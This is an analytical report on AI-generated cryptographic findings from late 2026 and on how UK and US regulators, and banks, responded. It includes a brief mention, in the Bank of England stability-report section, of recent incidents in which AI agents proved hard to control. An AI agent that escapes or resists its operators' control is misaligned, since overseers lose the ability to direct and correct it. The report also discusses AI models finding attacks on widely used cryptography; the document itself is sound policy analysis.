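The new method becomes cheaper only when *n* is above about 5,370. At *n* = 256 the old method takes some 51 million steps, which a laptop can do in about a second, whereas no computer will ever finish 2⁵²⁴ steps. (This imaginary cipher would be worthless at that size, but because of the old method.)

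If a later researcher cut the constant from 2⁵⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰, the new method would outperform the old one from about *n* = 354. At *n* = 256 it would still be worse by a factor of about 340, but the cipher's designers would no longer feel safe. Aaronson warns of this kind of progress when he writes that constants "can be and very often are improved".

The real attack also takes far more computation than the formula $n^{\log_2 n}$ in the earlier table suggests. For *n* = 256 the formula gives 2⁶⁴, which does not sound galactic, but it describes only growth and leaves out constants, including any that multiply the exponent. If the exponent were multiplied by 20, a number chosen only for illustration, 2⁶⁴ would become 2¹²⁸⁰.

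CIRG also points out that Anthropic's speed-up appears as *n*, the size of each structured component, increases. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components. ML-KEM-512 has two, and ML-KEM-1024 has four. In CIRG's formula for the running time, the number of components helps set the exponent, so each extra component makes the new attack much slower. A scheme that gained strength by enlarging *n* would be more exposed to the attack. FN-DSA, another lattice signature scheme from NIST, uses sizes of 512 and 1,024, but Ryan considers those much too small for the attack as well.

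None of this rules out a better attack that does work at *n* = 256. Ryan thinks cryptographers should reassess the strength of the standards because of the result, and expects that working out what it means for them will take weeks or months. CIRG expects improvements but leaves open whether they will reduce the computing resources needed to break the standards.

### Lattice attacks based on OpenAI's theorem

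CIRG also mentions recent attacks, unrelated to Anthropic's paper, on structured lattices. They sound more alarming because they run on ordinary computers, and they use a theorem that OpenAI announced on 26 October.

The theorem is about determining whether any combination of true and false values for the variables in a logical expression makes the whole expression true. Trying every combination means checking about a million for 20 variables and more than 10³⁰ for 100. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, in the worst case, the time any method needs must grow exponentially with the number of variables (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic published its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a day later.

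Researchers then used OpenAI's theorem to derive attacks on structured lattices. CIRG calls these attacks "slightly subexponential", meaning that the exponent in the amount of computation they need grows a little more slowly than the size of the problem. This is a far smaller gain than Anthropic's quasi-polynomial result, but an attacker would not need a quantum computer.

OpenAI's algorithm offers no gain on any input that a computer can handle. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using OpenAI's own choice of parameters, that the algorithm just tries every combination when there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store an input of that size. Anthropic's attack, by contrast, would do something new on a real ML-KEM key, though it would take an absurd amount of computation.

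The lattice attacks also have this problem. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives one such attack under stated assumptions. Its author line reads "ChatGPT (with a lot of prompting from Nigel Paul Smart)". Smart does not present the attack as practical, and says it would overtake existing methods only at an astronomical size.

A similar scare about elliptic curves began on 24 November, when a preprint appeared with a subexponential method for discrete logarithms, the type of problem that elliptic-curve cryptography depends on. Satoru Kanno, a Japanese technology executive, soon published a reading of it titled "Is it true that 'ECDSA has been broken'?", referring to a widely used elliptic-curve signature scheme (菅野, *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*). On 28 November Coinbase wrote that nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical break of a major blockchain's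 signatures. Coinbase has an interest in calming its customers, but most of those signatures use elliptic curves, and anybody who could forge them could steal a great deal of money, which the public would be able to see.

### The dispute over the announcement

In *Cryptopocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht called the main paper "a total nothing result" and accused Anthropic of "causing unnecessary panic". He thought the company could have posted the papers in mid-November without harm, but that it instead briefed a large group, kept the results under embargo and let rumours spread. Galbraith, more mildly, called the result "over-hyped".

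Aaronson had a similar complaint. He did not understand why Anthropic had not released the paper as soon as the rumours started, since it posed no imminent threat. Many people blamed him for the panic, and one critic had demanded that his university fire him. He defended his posts by saying that readers had asked him direct questions and he had refused to lie.

Recht is right about the practical danger, but he understates the result's importance. He describes its target as "a very particular proposed post-quantum encryption scheme", although most browsers already use ML-KEM and governments have told organisations across their economies to adopt it. He also doubts that anyone will ever build a useful quantum computer. If he is right, the migration to post-quantum encryption matters as little as Anthropic's result.

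There was a reasonable case for a short delay. In June, Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about its attack on their scheme. It published the attack in July, and nobody panicked. This time, the two weeks let CIRG study the papers, so reporters had an expert assessment to quote on the day of publication. If Anthropic had published 283 pages of new mathematics without one, the headlines might have been just as bad.

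Anthropic's silence over the final weekend is harder to defend. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said publicly that he had seen a "very significant" result and that it did not concern RSA. Anthropic could have said the same, but it did not reply when Otto asked about the rumours. A company that denies false rumours will seem to confirm any rumour it later declines to deny, so there is some reason for a general policy of saying nothing. That reason was weaker here because Aaronson had already said publicly that a theoretical result was on its way.

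Few of the critics thought Anthropic should have kept the papers secret, and a recent case supports publishing. In April 2024 a researcher named Chen announced a quantum algorithm that would have undermined lattice cryptography, including the unstructured kind. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in it, and Chen withdrew the claim the same month. If Chen had not published the algorithm, the few people who knew of it might have gone on believing that it broke lattice cryptography.

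Publication also helps people choose between structured and unstructured lattices for systems that will last for decades. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer and member of CIRG, goes further and argues that governments should pay for the strongest AI models to attack cryptographic methods, so that defenders learn about weaknesses before their adversaries do.

Attackers can build on published findings, but defenders should have time to respond to improvements in this attack, because it would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations and no suitable quantum computer exists. They would have less time if a finding were closer to being practical, and the discovery that US agencies announced on 2 December affected cryptography already in use.

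## The Prudential Regulation Authority's warning of 1 December 2026

Braddick spoke to MPs at the end of an autumn in which UK regulators had repeatedly warned financial firms about AI. Most of the earlier warnings concerned software flaws. The Bank of England turned to cryptography in late November, a few days before the hearing.

### Warnings about software flaws

In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI (the most capable models). They told firms to be ready to fix large numbers of weaknesses that outsiders find, and to consider automated defences that could work as fast as AI-driven attacks.

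On 3 October, Hodge reported the FCA's warning that AI was exposing weaknesses because firms' existing controls could not match the risks that new technology creates or exploits. In *UK FCA tells firms to prepare for vulnerability wave*, a summary of the regulator's findings, the law firm Linklaters reported that several firms had described frontier AI as a stress test of their defences. The FCA told firms to expect bottlenecks in confirming that flaws are real, testing patches and making repairs.

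To see why the bottlenecks matter, suppose AI tools find 100 genuine flaws a week at a bank that can fix 80. The backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 1,040 after a year. If better tools find 200 a week, it grows by 120 a week and reaches 6,240. Another tool that finds flaws would only add to the backlog. The bank needs more people to test patches, or a good way to decide which flaws can wait. Those are decisions about money and risk, which helps explain why the FCA wanted boards to be able to show who was in charge of cyber work that uses AI, what limits applied to it and how important risks reached senior managers.

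On 19 November the PRA, the FCA and the Bank published two documents that are easy to confuse. One was draft guidance on general cyber risk. Shepherd's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (2026) reported that the guidance explained how existing rules applied and added no new ones. The regulators wrote it mainly for banks, building societies and insurers, but also told payment firms, electronic money firms and investment exchanges to follow it. They wanted boards to take responsibility for cyber risk. Investment Week's *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise* (2026) noted that the guidance covered both preparing for attacks and recovering from them.

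The FCA had received more reports of cyber incidents in October than in any other month of the previous year and a half. That could mean more attacks, better detection or more diligent reporting, so the figure alone does not show how much the danger had grown.

Braddick said on publication that regulators needed to know that firms had strong controls and could also "detect, contain and recover quickly from incidents". This helps explain her later evidence, because a contingency plan for cryptography also assumes that a defence may fail.

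The other document, a set of effective practices, dealt with AI. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) described it as non-binding and outside the consultation on the draft guidance. The regulators' main concern was that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack that uses it. A bank that takes 14 days to install a patch has 16 days to spare if attackers need 30 days to exploit the flaw, but is exposed for 11 days if they need only 3.

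A bank that skips tests to patch a week sooner may cause the kind of outage it is trying to prevent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks.

None of this would help against a mathematical advance, which leaves no faulty code to patch. But the two kinds of risk overlap. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reported that experts think AI could help attackers find outdated encryption software or badly managed keys at banks. Attackers could then get around a bank's cryptography without any advance in mathematics.

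### Cryptography as a risk to the financial system

In its *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November, the Bank of England wrote that developments in AI were making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability". It pointed to more sophisticated AI agents, better open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and recent incidents that showed how hard agents were to control. It was also concerned that financial firms increasingly depended on the same technologies and providers.

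The Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press reported that the Bank had, for the first time in these twice-yearly reports, asked firms to prioritise updating the security of their information systems, including cryptographic migration. Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026) reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had indicated that systemically important institutions, whose failure would damage many others, should try to move faster than the NCSC's general timetable.

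A committee that watches the whole financial system has good reason to care about cryptography, because banks use the same few methods. Suppose 20 banks each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious outage in a given year, and the causes are unrelated. The chance that all 20 have one in the same year is 0.01²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰, which is negligible. Now suppose all 20 also rely on one signature method, which has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing that year. The chance that all 20 are in trouble at once is now at least 1 in 1,000. The shared method could therefore be a greater threat to the system than any single bank's computers, even if it is much more reliable.

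Migration also competes for money with other large investments that firms have to make. The Bank's report listed several, including AI, keeping critical services running through severe disruption, and tokenisation (recording assets such as bonds as digital tokens).

At the same time, Cailian Press reported, the Bank planned a further cut in banks' capital requirements. Capital is the funding from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses. The cut need not conflict with the warning about cyber risk, because capital would be of limited use here. It can cover the cost of a fraud but not help a bank tell a forged signature from a genuine one. Martin Moloney, deputy secretary general of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, similarly told a London conference on 3 December that more capital was not necessarily the right protection against cyberattacks,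 according to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*.

Clancy (2026), in *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security*, reported that the Bank had also urged firms at an industry roundtable to move quickly on cryptography. The article appeared early on 30 November, and Anthropic published its lattice papers late that day, so the Bank was not reacting to their publication. Some outsiders had seen drafts since 16 November, and it is not public whether anyone at the Bank knew of them. Either way, the Bank already had reason to want faster progress, because the G7 cyber agencies had warned in September that quantum computers might arrive sooner than expected.

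### What Braddick told MPs

The Treasury Committee is the group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the financial regulators. Dame Meg Hillier chaired the committee in April when it examined Braddick's appointment. Braddick appeared before it again on Tuesday 1 December, when regulators discussed how developments in AI could affect the security of the financial system.

Business Quarter gave the fullest account the next day. It reported her as saying that regulators were concerned about what recent cryptographic research could mean for financial firms, and that banks and insurers should therefore have contingency plans for possible weaknesses in their cryptographic systems. She also told MPs that a new body, the Systemic Resilience Council, would first meet the following day.

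The Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post covered her warning in one sentence and described it slightly differently. In that version, the plans were meant to protect encryption systems from rapid advances in AI. Business Quarter's version makes more sense as a request to banks. Although a bank can protect its software from attackers, it has no way to prevent a discovery that breaks the mathematical method behind its encryption. It can only prepare to limit the damage and switch to another method.

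The strongest version of the warning comes from CFi.CN, which reported Braddick as saying that the risk of decryption had previously seemed to come mainly from quantum computers, that frontier AI now appeared to be a new threat, and that she was very worried about the cryptography protecting the global financial system. CFi.CN is not the most careful source, since it dated her evidence to the same day as the US agencies' statement, which was issued a day later. "Very worried" is also a translation back from Chinese, and she may have said "very concerned", a more routine phrase for a British regulator.

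All three accounts paraphrase her and report that she linked AI to a risk to cryptography. Business Quarter and Reuters also report that she wanted contingency plans. Her tone and exact reasoning are much less certain.

The accounts mention no deadline for the plans and no list of what they should contain. They also do not report her naming a cryptographic method that worried her, or saying whether the PRA would ask to see the plans. On this evidence, a bank could have met her request with a short, untested plan.

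There is a case for making the request so general. Regulators cannot know which method will fail next, and naming one would encourage banks to prepare only for that failure. It might also add to the rumours already circulating that week. A small insurer also needs a very different plan from a bank that clears payments for others. But without any common standard, the PRA would find it hard to compare firms or tell whether the sector as a whole was prepared. A general request makes sense as a first step if supervisors follow it with specific questions.

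It is not public whether Braddick had in mind only Anthropic's papers or also the discovery that US agencies announced the next day. Business Quarter wrote that her comments followed the publication of the papers, but this does not show what she knew. If CFi.CN's account is accurate, she contrasted quantum computers with AI. Anthropic's attack needs a quantum computer, so she may have been thinking of something that does not need one. But she could equally have meant that AI speeds up the search for weaknesses of every kind, and Anthropic's papers would be a good example of that.

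### The NCSC's assessment on the same day

The NCSC also responded to Anthropic's papers on 1 December, in more reassuring terms. It acknowledged a theoretical advance on one of the mathematical problems behind the post-quantum standards but found no practical threat to ML-KEM or ML-DSA, because an attack would need computation "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer", as Woollacott reported. This agrees with CIRG's estimate of more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

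Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to keep preparing to migrate on the existing timetable, including the 2031 date for high-priority systems. He said their business plans should include the necessary investment, and that they needed a clear view of their data, assets and suppliers. That work would improve their security in other ways.

On the same day, a regulator told banks to prepare for weakened cryptography and the government's technical experts told them that the new research did not weaken it in practice. Both can be right, because the NCSC was judging whether a particular set of results endangered particular standards, while Braddick was asking what banks would do if a later result did.

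A bank can work out what a plan is worth, as this example with invented figures shows. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance over the next five years that somebody finds a practical attack on a method the bank still uses. The bank would need 20 days to restore its services safely without a plan, and 5 days with one. If each lost day costs £50 million, the plan would save £750 million in a crisis, and its expected value is 2 per cent of that, or £15 million. A plan that costs £3 million is therefore worth buying, even though there is a 98 per cent chance that the bank will not need it in those five years.

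In this example, the plan is worth its cost if the chance of a practical attack is above 0.4 per cent. The NCSC's statement is good evidence that Anthropic's attack will not lead to a practical one. It is much weaker evidence that the total chance, from every possible discovery about every method in use, is below 0.4 per cent. AI had also just produced an unexpected result about problems that experts had studied for years, which is a reason to be less confident that the next surprise is far away.

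The sum leaves out losses to anyone other than the bank. If a bank cannot send payments, its customers' landlords, suppliers and house sellers do not get paid, and other banks may run short of money they were expecting. The bank bears only part of these losses, so it will tend to spend too little on preparation, which is the usual reason for a regulator to step in.

Banks still need a contingency plan even though the timetable is unchanged, because experts could be wrong about when current encryption will be broken or whether its replacement is secure. A bank could follow the NCSC's dates exactly and still use RSA in some low-priority systems in 2034. If a practical attack on RSA appeared in 2029, the bank would need to know which of those systems to disconnect and what to use in their place. A bank that had finished its migration would face the same questions if researchers found a weakness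 in ML-KEM.

A second project could compete with the migration for the same few specialists. A bank with ten people who understand its cryptography may not want to take two of them off the migration to write about an event that may never happen. But much of the work is the same for both projects, beginning with the inventory of where the bank uses cryptography. The NCSC also recommends cryptographic agility, the ability to change methods without redesigning the system, which would make both the planned replacement and an emergency one quicker.

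Some banks had probably not done this yet. According to the same Reuters story, the Swiss financial regulator FINMA reported on 3 December that its survey had found institutions without action plans or concrete strategies for quantum-safe encryption. Experts had discussed the quantum threat to encryption for three decades. UK firms may be better prepared, but nobody has published comparable figures for them.

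A public warning can also do harm, since doubt about the safeguards may be enough to make people move their money. Braddick's warning carried some of this risk because it came during the rumours about RSA. The NCSC's statement that the new research posed no practical danger probably reduced the risk by reassuring customers, while boards still had a reason to prepare.

### The Systemic Resilience Council

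The Systemic Resilience Council met for the first time on Wednesday 2 December. The Bank had set out its plans for the council in the November stability report. The council brings together regulators and senior people from financial institutions and infrastructure providers to agree on shared priorities for resilience and coordinate the response to system-wide risks.

Cryptographic migration is hard for firms to manage separately. The first bank to adopt a new method has to discover its faults, and gets little protection against forgery until the others stop accepting old signatures. Each bank therefore has some reason to let another go first, though an agreed date for migration would weaken that reason.

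The council may also help with suppliers. Business Quarter pointed out that when several institutions rely on one infrastructure provider, its ability to upgrade affects them all. Suppose five banks use a payment processor that will not support post-quantum signatures until 2032. None of them can stop using old signatures for that connection before then, even if its own systems are ready in 2029. The processor would find it harder to put off a joint request from all five, made with the Bank of England present, than a request from one bank.

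At the first meeting, the Bank told lenders to move to post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible. Reuters reported this on 4 December, citing two people briefed on the discussion. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026), The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026) and Business Quarter all relied on the Reuters report, so they add no independent confirmation. The account is still plausible because it matches what the Bank had said in its stability report and at the roundtable.

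The PRA's push towards the new standards still makes sense, even though Anthropic had weakened the theory behind them two days earlier. A large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves, while the best attack Anthropic found on ML-KEM would be infeasible even on a far bigger machine. Banks can also keep the old method running alongside the new one.

The better argument against hurrying is that a bank under pressure might build ML-KEM into its systems as rigidly as it once built in RSA, and then find it just as hard to replace if ML-KEM failed. To satisfy both the Bank's message and Braddick's, a bank would have to use the migration to make its cryptography easier to replace, which may take longer at the start.

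The Bank's request also went further than the NCSC's timetable without contradicting it. The NCSC's dates apply to all organisations, and the Financial Policy Committee had already said that the most important financial firms should aim to beat them. Most large banks have valuable information, critical infrastructure and complex technology, and on the day of the council's meeting the NCSC repeated its advice that organisations with any of these should prioritise migration work ahead of January 2031.

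By 5 December, nobody had published a replacement timetable or a revised statutory deadline, according to Business Quarter. For timing, lenders still had only the NCSC's dates and the Bank's wish that the largest firms finish earlier.

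## The discovery announced on 2 December with its details withheld

On 2 December, the day the Systemic Resilience Council first met, three US government agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. The agencies gave no details of the discoveries, whereas Anthropic had published its lattice papers in full two days earlier.

### The US statements

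The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and CISA helps civilian organisations defend themselves. In a joint statement on the NSA's website, the agencies wrote that American companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, they judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They still wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly, because AI was improving fast.

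The NSA also issued its own call, telling the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These systems are the US government's most sensitive classified and military networks. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency as saying that the discoveries and quantum computing together posed "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, calls such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

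The call did not apply to banks, but the accompanying guidance would be useful to them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to list their public-key methods, modernise the systems that manage their keys and certificates, and decide what to do about equipment that cannot be patched. The agency also told them to move to TLS 1.3, the newest version. Much of the migration depends on this step, because engineers are adding post-quantum methods to TLS 1.3 and not to older versions.

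Some of the urgency was unrelated to the discovery. An existing rule requires new purchases for national security systems to use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, 30 days after the guidance appeared.

The NSA also told operators to find and remove several methods that it does not approve for government use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies widely rely on some of them. The list does not necessarily show what AI has broken, though Tsai quotes a cryptography engineer, Filippo Valsorda, who inferred from the advisory which methods were probably weak.

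The list is poor evidence for that, because the NSA could have published the same one whichever method the discovery concerned. As Matishak and Martin point out, the NSA did not say that anyone had broken or weakened the listed methods, and it had not approved any of them for national security systems. An operator who had followed the rules would not be using them.

For systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum methods, the NSA suggested larger versions of established methods as a stopgap, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. By NIST's usual estimate, the best published attack on an ordinary computer needs about 2¹¹² steps against a 2,048-bit key and 2¹²⁸ against a 3,072-bit key, about 65,000 times as many. The longer key would help much less against a quantum computer, because the number of operations in Shor's method grows roughly with the cube of the key length. Breaking a key 1.5 times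 as long takes only about 3.4 times as many operations.

Nobody outside the small group that knows the discovery can do this calculation for it, because the answer depends on how fast the computation needed for the attack grows with the size of the key. The suggestion also does not prove that RSA is unaffected, since a stopgap only has to be better than what it replaces.

### Whether the agencies contradicted each other

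Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, wrote that American security agencies "can't agree on whether AI is a threat to encryption", and the article's subheading described the NSA as disagreeing with the US government. This reading is understandable, because the agencies denied an "immediate" threat on the same day the NSA called for "immediate" action.

But the NSA put its name to both documents, and they are compatible. A distant threat can require immediate action if that action takes a long time. Suppose a military network takes 5 years to migrate and carries data that must stay secret for 25 years. By Mosca's inequality, some of its traffic is exposed unless the old encryption holds for at least 30 years. Its operators should start now even if they think a practical attack is 20 years away.

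The joint statement was for American industry and the public, while the NSA was writing to people who run classified networks. Foreign intelligence services target those networks and can spend far more on an attack than most criminals can, so an attack too expensive to become widespread might still be worthwhile for them.

In their joint statement, the agencies denied that the threat was both immediate and widespread. Read strictly, this does not rule out a threat that is immediate for a few valuable targets, or one that becomes widespread in several years. The agencies may not have chosen each word so carefully, but a large bank is a valuable target and should not take the sentence as assurance that it is safe.

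Anthropic's lattice papers added to the confusion. Otto presented the NSA's push as a result of them. Matishak and Martin thought it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to that research. They noted that the NSA had mentioned "companies" in the plural and had left the lattice-based standards unchanged.

### Confirmation from the UK

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, responded the same day. The NCSC advised "urgent action" on migration in the headline of his statement, but Horne's advice, as Otto quotes it, depended on the organisation. He said that those the NCSC already wanted to move first, which include most large banks, should speed up. They could start by adopting the NCSC's recommended post-quantum settings for TLS and finding out what their cloud providers planned. He recommended "a measured approach" for most other users.

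On 3 December the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms currently in use. He said it was "not in the same ballpark" as the research Anthropic had published that Monday. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. When asked who had made the discovery, Whitehouse referred journalists to the NSA.

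This is the best public evidence that the discovery is real, because the NCSC employs people who can judge such a claim and had little to gain by exaggerating it. The public does not know how much of the mathematics the NCSC had seen or checked for itself.

Whitehouse also said that "there is no immediate threat", a stronger assurance than the US joint statement gave. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he said would remain "the domain of national security". He said people should generally not worry about the security of their bank accounts.

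That is less comforting for the banks, because states attack banks too. In 2016 attackers whom the US later linked to North Korea sent fraudulent payment instructions in the name of Bangladesh's central bank and stole $81 million. They broke into the bank's computers to do it, but an attacker who could forge digital signatures might not need to.

The NCSC did not change its timetable, but Whitehouse said that some organisations had treated the dates as more optional than intended and could no longer excuse delay by arguing that a capable quantum computer might never exist.

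The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office agreed with the NSA that day that the advances might present a serious risk, but considered the danger neither imminent nor pervasive. A spokesperson said that banks and phone and browser makers would make the necessary changes, and that the public should keep their devices up to date. According to 金融界's *英美一致认为人工智能对密码学的风险并非迫在眉睫* (2026), a Chinese report of the same remarks, the spokesperson also said that businesses were already preparing.

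Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026) reported the next day that the chair of Parliament's technology committee wanted urgent regulation.

### Companies, standards and markets

Late on 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle announced that they "strongly support" the US guidance and would help others to follow it. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) is two sentences long and contains nothing about the discovery. The statement matters to banks mainly because banks and their customers depend on these companies' software and cloud services.

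Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote on social media that the company had received a briefing, that the matter was "a big deal", and that it could not give all the details yet. He told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. That is a sensible planning assumption, since the migration replaces both anyway, but it does not reveal what the briefing was about. Postlethwaite told the Science Media Centre that the tone of the post was "slightly unhelpful", and noted that a more moderate version had followed.

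On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's published results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also said it and other cryptographers urgently needed to re-evaluate their projections, given what AI could now do.

According to Segal, Elon Musk wrote that "older protocols are no longer secure", and the price of bitcoin fell as people worried about whether their holdings were safe. Tsai quotes a report that four bitcoin wallets, untouched since the network's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to newer kinds of address within hours of the warning. The earliest addresses often show the public key, from which someone with a good enough method could calculate the private key. Many newer ones show only a hash of the public key until the owner spends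 the coins.

Segal objected that the agencies had not said current encryption was unsafe. Similarly, experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt the new methods quickly. The fall in bitcoin's price is evidence of what its owners feared, and they knew no more about the discovery than anyone else. It also gave bank supervisors a small example of the loss of confidence that BIS had warned about.

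### What was public by 5 December

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly identified themselves as the discoverers. They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly reported them to the US government. The weaknesses lay in the mathematics, so they had always existed. They were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

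| Question | What was public by 5 December |
|---|---|
| Who made the discoveries? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately |
| When? | "In recent months", with no exact dates |
| Did both companies find the same weakness? | Not public |
| Which algorithms are affected? | Some that are in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Not public |
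| What would an attack cost? | Not public |

Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, inferred that the flaws probably affect the same older systems that post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace. That is likely, because otherwise the recommended remedy would not help. But those systems include nearly all the public-key cryptography that banks use, so the inference does little to help banks identify which of their systems are at risk.

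Before the companies spoke, Postlethwaite had listed three developments that would explain the warnings: a new method for ordinary computers, a more efficient one for quantum computers, and better error correction in quantum computers. He said that no public information made any of them more or less plausible. The companies' description of weaknesses in the mathematics fits either new method but does not fit error correction well.

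The cost of exploiting the weaknesses is just as uncertain. Vladi Sassone, a professor of cyber security at the University of Southampton, told the Science Media Centre that cost and other technical obstacles made them impractical to exploit for now. This agrees with the official assurances, but Sassone described it as the current understanding and gave no figure.

The companies' own plans may be more informative than their descriptions of the discovery. They have brought forward the migration of their own systems "from several years out" to the first half of 2027, and will finish the critical ones earlier. They know what the weaknesses are, and hurrying will cost them money and take up engineers' time. A bank should not simply copy the date, though, because both companies are young, with few old systems to replace, and are unusually attractive targets for foreign spies. They also have a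 reputation to protect after announcing the problem. Even so, the people who know most about the discovery plan to finish several years before the NCSC's 2031 date for high-priority systems.

### The argument over secrecy

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods, because somebody who knows which algorithm is weak, and roughly why, can concentrate on it. AI models can now do much of the mathematics that would once have taken a team of specialists. Researchers who find a software flaw face the same problem, and they usually tell the developer privately and publish once a patch is out. Here the repair will take years, so following that practice could mean withholding the details for years.

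Segal, like others, welcomes how the companies handled the discovery, and hopes that AI labs and the government will coordinate in the same way over other breakthroughs. The NSA has a conflict of interest because it also breaks foreign codes and could gain from a weakness that other countries have not fixed. But a public call for faster migration works against its interest in codebreaking.

Without the details, banks cannot tell which systems to fix first. Suppose a bank has 400 systems, 100 for each of four older methods, and can upgrade 100 a year. If it knew which method was weak, it could replace every affected system in the first year. If it has to upgrade in an order unrelated to the weakness, it will have replaced only about 25 of them by then, and may not reach the last until the end of the fourth year. The bank also cannot tell whether one of its other older methods would be a safe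 stopgap, or whether the older half of a hybrid scheme still adds any protection.

Postlethwaite pointed to another drawback, predicting "much (often baseless) speculation" about the reasons for the warnings. Rumours about RSA had already spread quickly in November. But Aaronson's argument for releasing the lattice paper early is harder to make here, because no outsider can say that this discovery is as impractical as the lattice result.

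How long secrecy protects people depends on how soon somebody else makes the same discovery. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, worked out the method now called RSA in 1973, and its better-known inventors found it independently and published it about four years later. By 1974, IBM researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for attacking ciphers, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics published it around 1990. IBM had already strengthened the DES cipher against the technique, so DES users were protected without knowing about it. Banks today, by contrast, are still waiting for most of their encryption replacements.

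AI will probably shorten these gaps. Two companies working separately both found weaknesses within months, and if they found the same one, another lab with similar models could probably find it too. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography, but those safeguards do not apply to labs with their own models. To defend testing their models, the companies cite Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument also implies that secrecy offers only temporary protection. If three other groups each had a 20 per cent chance a year of finding the weakness, the chance that none had found it after two years would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent.

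Withholding the methods of attack therefore seems right for now, since a bank can replace its software without them. Keeping the names of the affected algorithms from every bank is harder to justify. Publishing the names would show attackers where to look, but officials could brief the most important banks and their suppliers in confidence, as somebody evidently briefed Cloudflare. It is not public whether any UK bank, or the PRA, has had such a briefing. A bank without one has to plan as if any public-key method it uses could fail.

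## What a bank's contingency plan has to cover

By 5 December the PRA had published no template for the contingency plans that Braddick wanted. A bank starting its plan that week had to assemble it from advice on migration and system design. The NCSC, CIRG and the G7's financial experts had each covered parts of the problem. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave the fullest treatment, surveying ways to make cryptography easier to replace.

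### Migration and contingency

During a migration, the bank works to a schedule, choosing the order of the work, replacing equipment as it wears out and testing each change first. It needs a contingency plan in case somebody else announces a weakness without notice before the bank's preferred replacement is ready. The plan's aim is to limit the harm until a lasting repair is possible, even if customers get a worse service.

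Barker and colleagues write that cryptographic methods rarely fail without warning, and point to the decades it took to move from DES to AES. They were writing a year before the AI results of late 2026, so the historical record may now be a weaker guide. In the worst case they describe, administrators switch off a flawed method before its replacement is in wide use and lose contact with everybody who has not upgraded.

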